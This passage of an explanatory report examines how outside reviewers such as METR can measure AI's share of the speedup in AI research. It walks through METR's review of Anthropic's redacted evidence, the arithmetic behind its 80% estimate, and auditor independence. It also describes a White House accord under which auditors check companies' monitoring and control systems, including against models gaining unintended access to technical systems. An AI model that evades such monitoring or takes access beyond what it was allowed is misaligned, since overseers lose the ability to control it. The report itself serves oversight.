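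Outside reviewers can privately check the evidence a lab doesn't publish. The main precedent is METR's assessment of Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own capability index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times what it was before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors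 had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the *acceleration*, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. That is about 38% of current progress (0.72 / 1.9), not counting any AI help that was already part of the old pace. This share depends heavily on the new pace. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, its share of progress is 7% at 1.1, 23% at 1.4, and 52% at 2.9.

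This is much better evidence than any earlier outside estimate, because METR could see unreleased models and training compute. But it still rests on scores, records and people's accounts, not on an experiment that took AI away. Even if training compute didn't grow faster, extra experiment compute could still have contributed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

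Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80% because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different figure.

Confidential review has already revealed a difference between what a company published and what it believed in private. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from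 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For the five designs, a reviewer with this kind of access could choose the benchmarks, draw the random sample of log entries and record the company's predictions for the larger runs, all before any results came in. The company would then have little room to select a flattering result. The reviewer could publish the final scores and error margins without describing any changes to the recipe.

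The reviewer would also have to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and disclose what access they had. It also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, although METR still depends on the companies' cooperation.

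### The White House accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The companies have since agreed to hire one by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

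The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that these auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to technical systems. Measuring AI's share of progress is a different job, and an auditor could confirm that all of those controls work without learning whether AI had sped up research at all. The accord also isn't legally binding, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for their tests.

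A company could still extend its auditor's job to cover AI-run research. The accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities as well as their alignment, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to agree on a common format for the log, so that "AI-proposed change" meant the same thing at every company.

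Access may not be the main obstacle, at least at Anthropic. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its planned evaluation by the consultancy Accenture looks less suitable. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for that evaluation directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The open letter warns against this kind of commercial tie.

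Even an independent auditor with full access could only examine what the company had recorded and the experiments it had agreed to run. The retraining test needs chips, and the other tests also need researchers the company would rather assign to its next model. The log is the most urgent of the five, because a company that saves its old recipes can use them to retrain models years later, but it can't reliably reconstruct who thought of each change.
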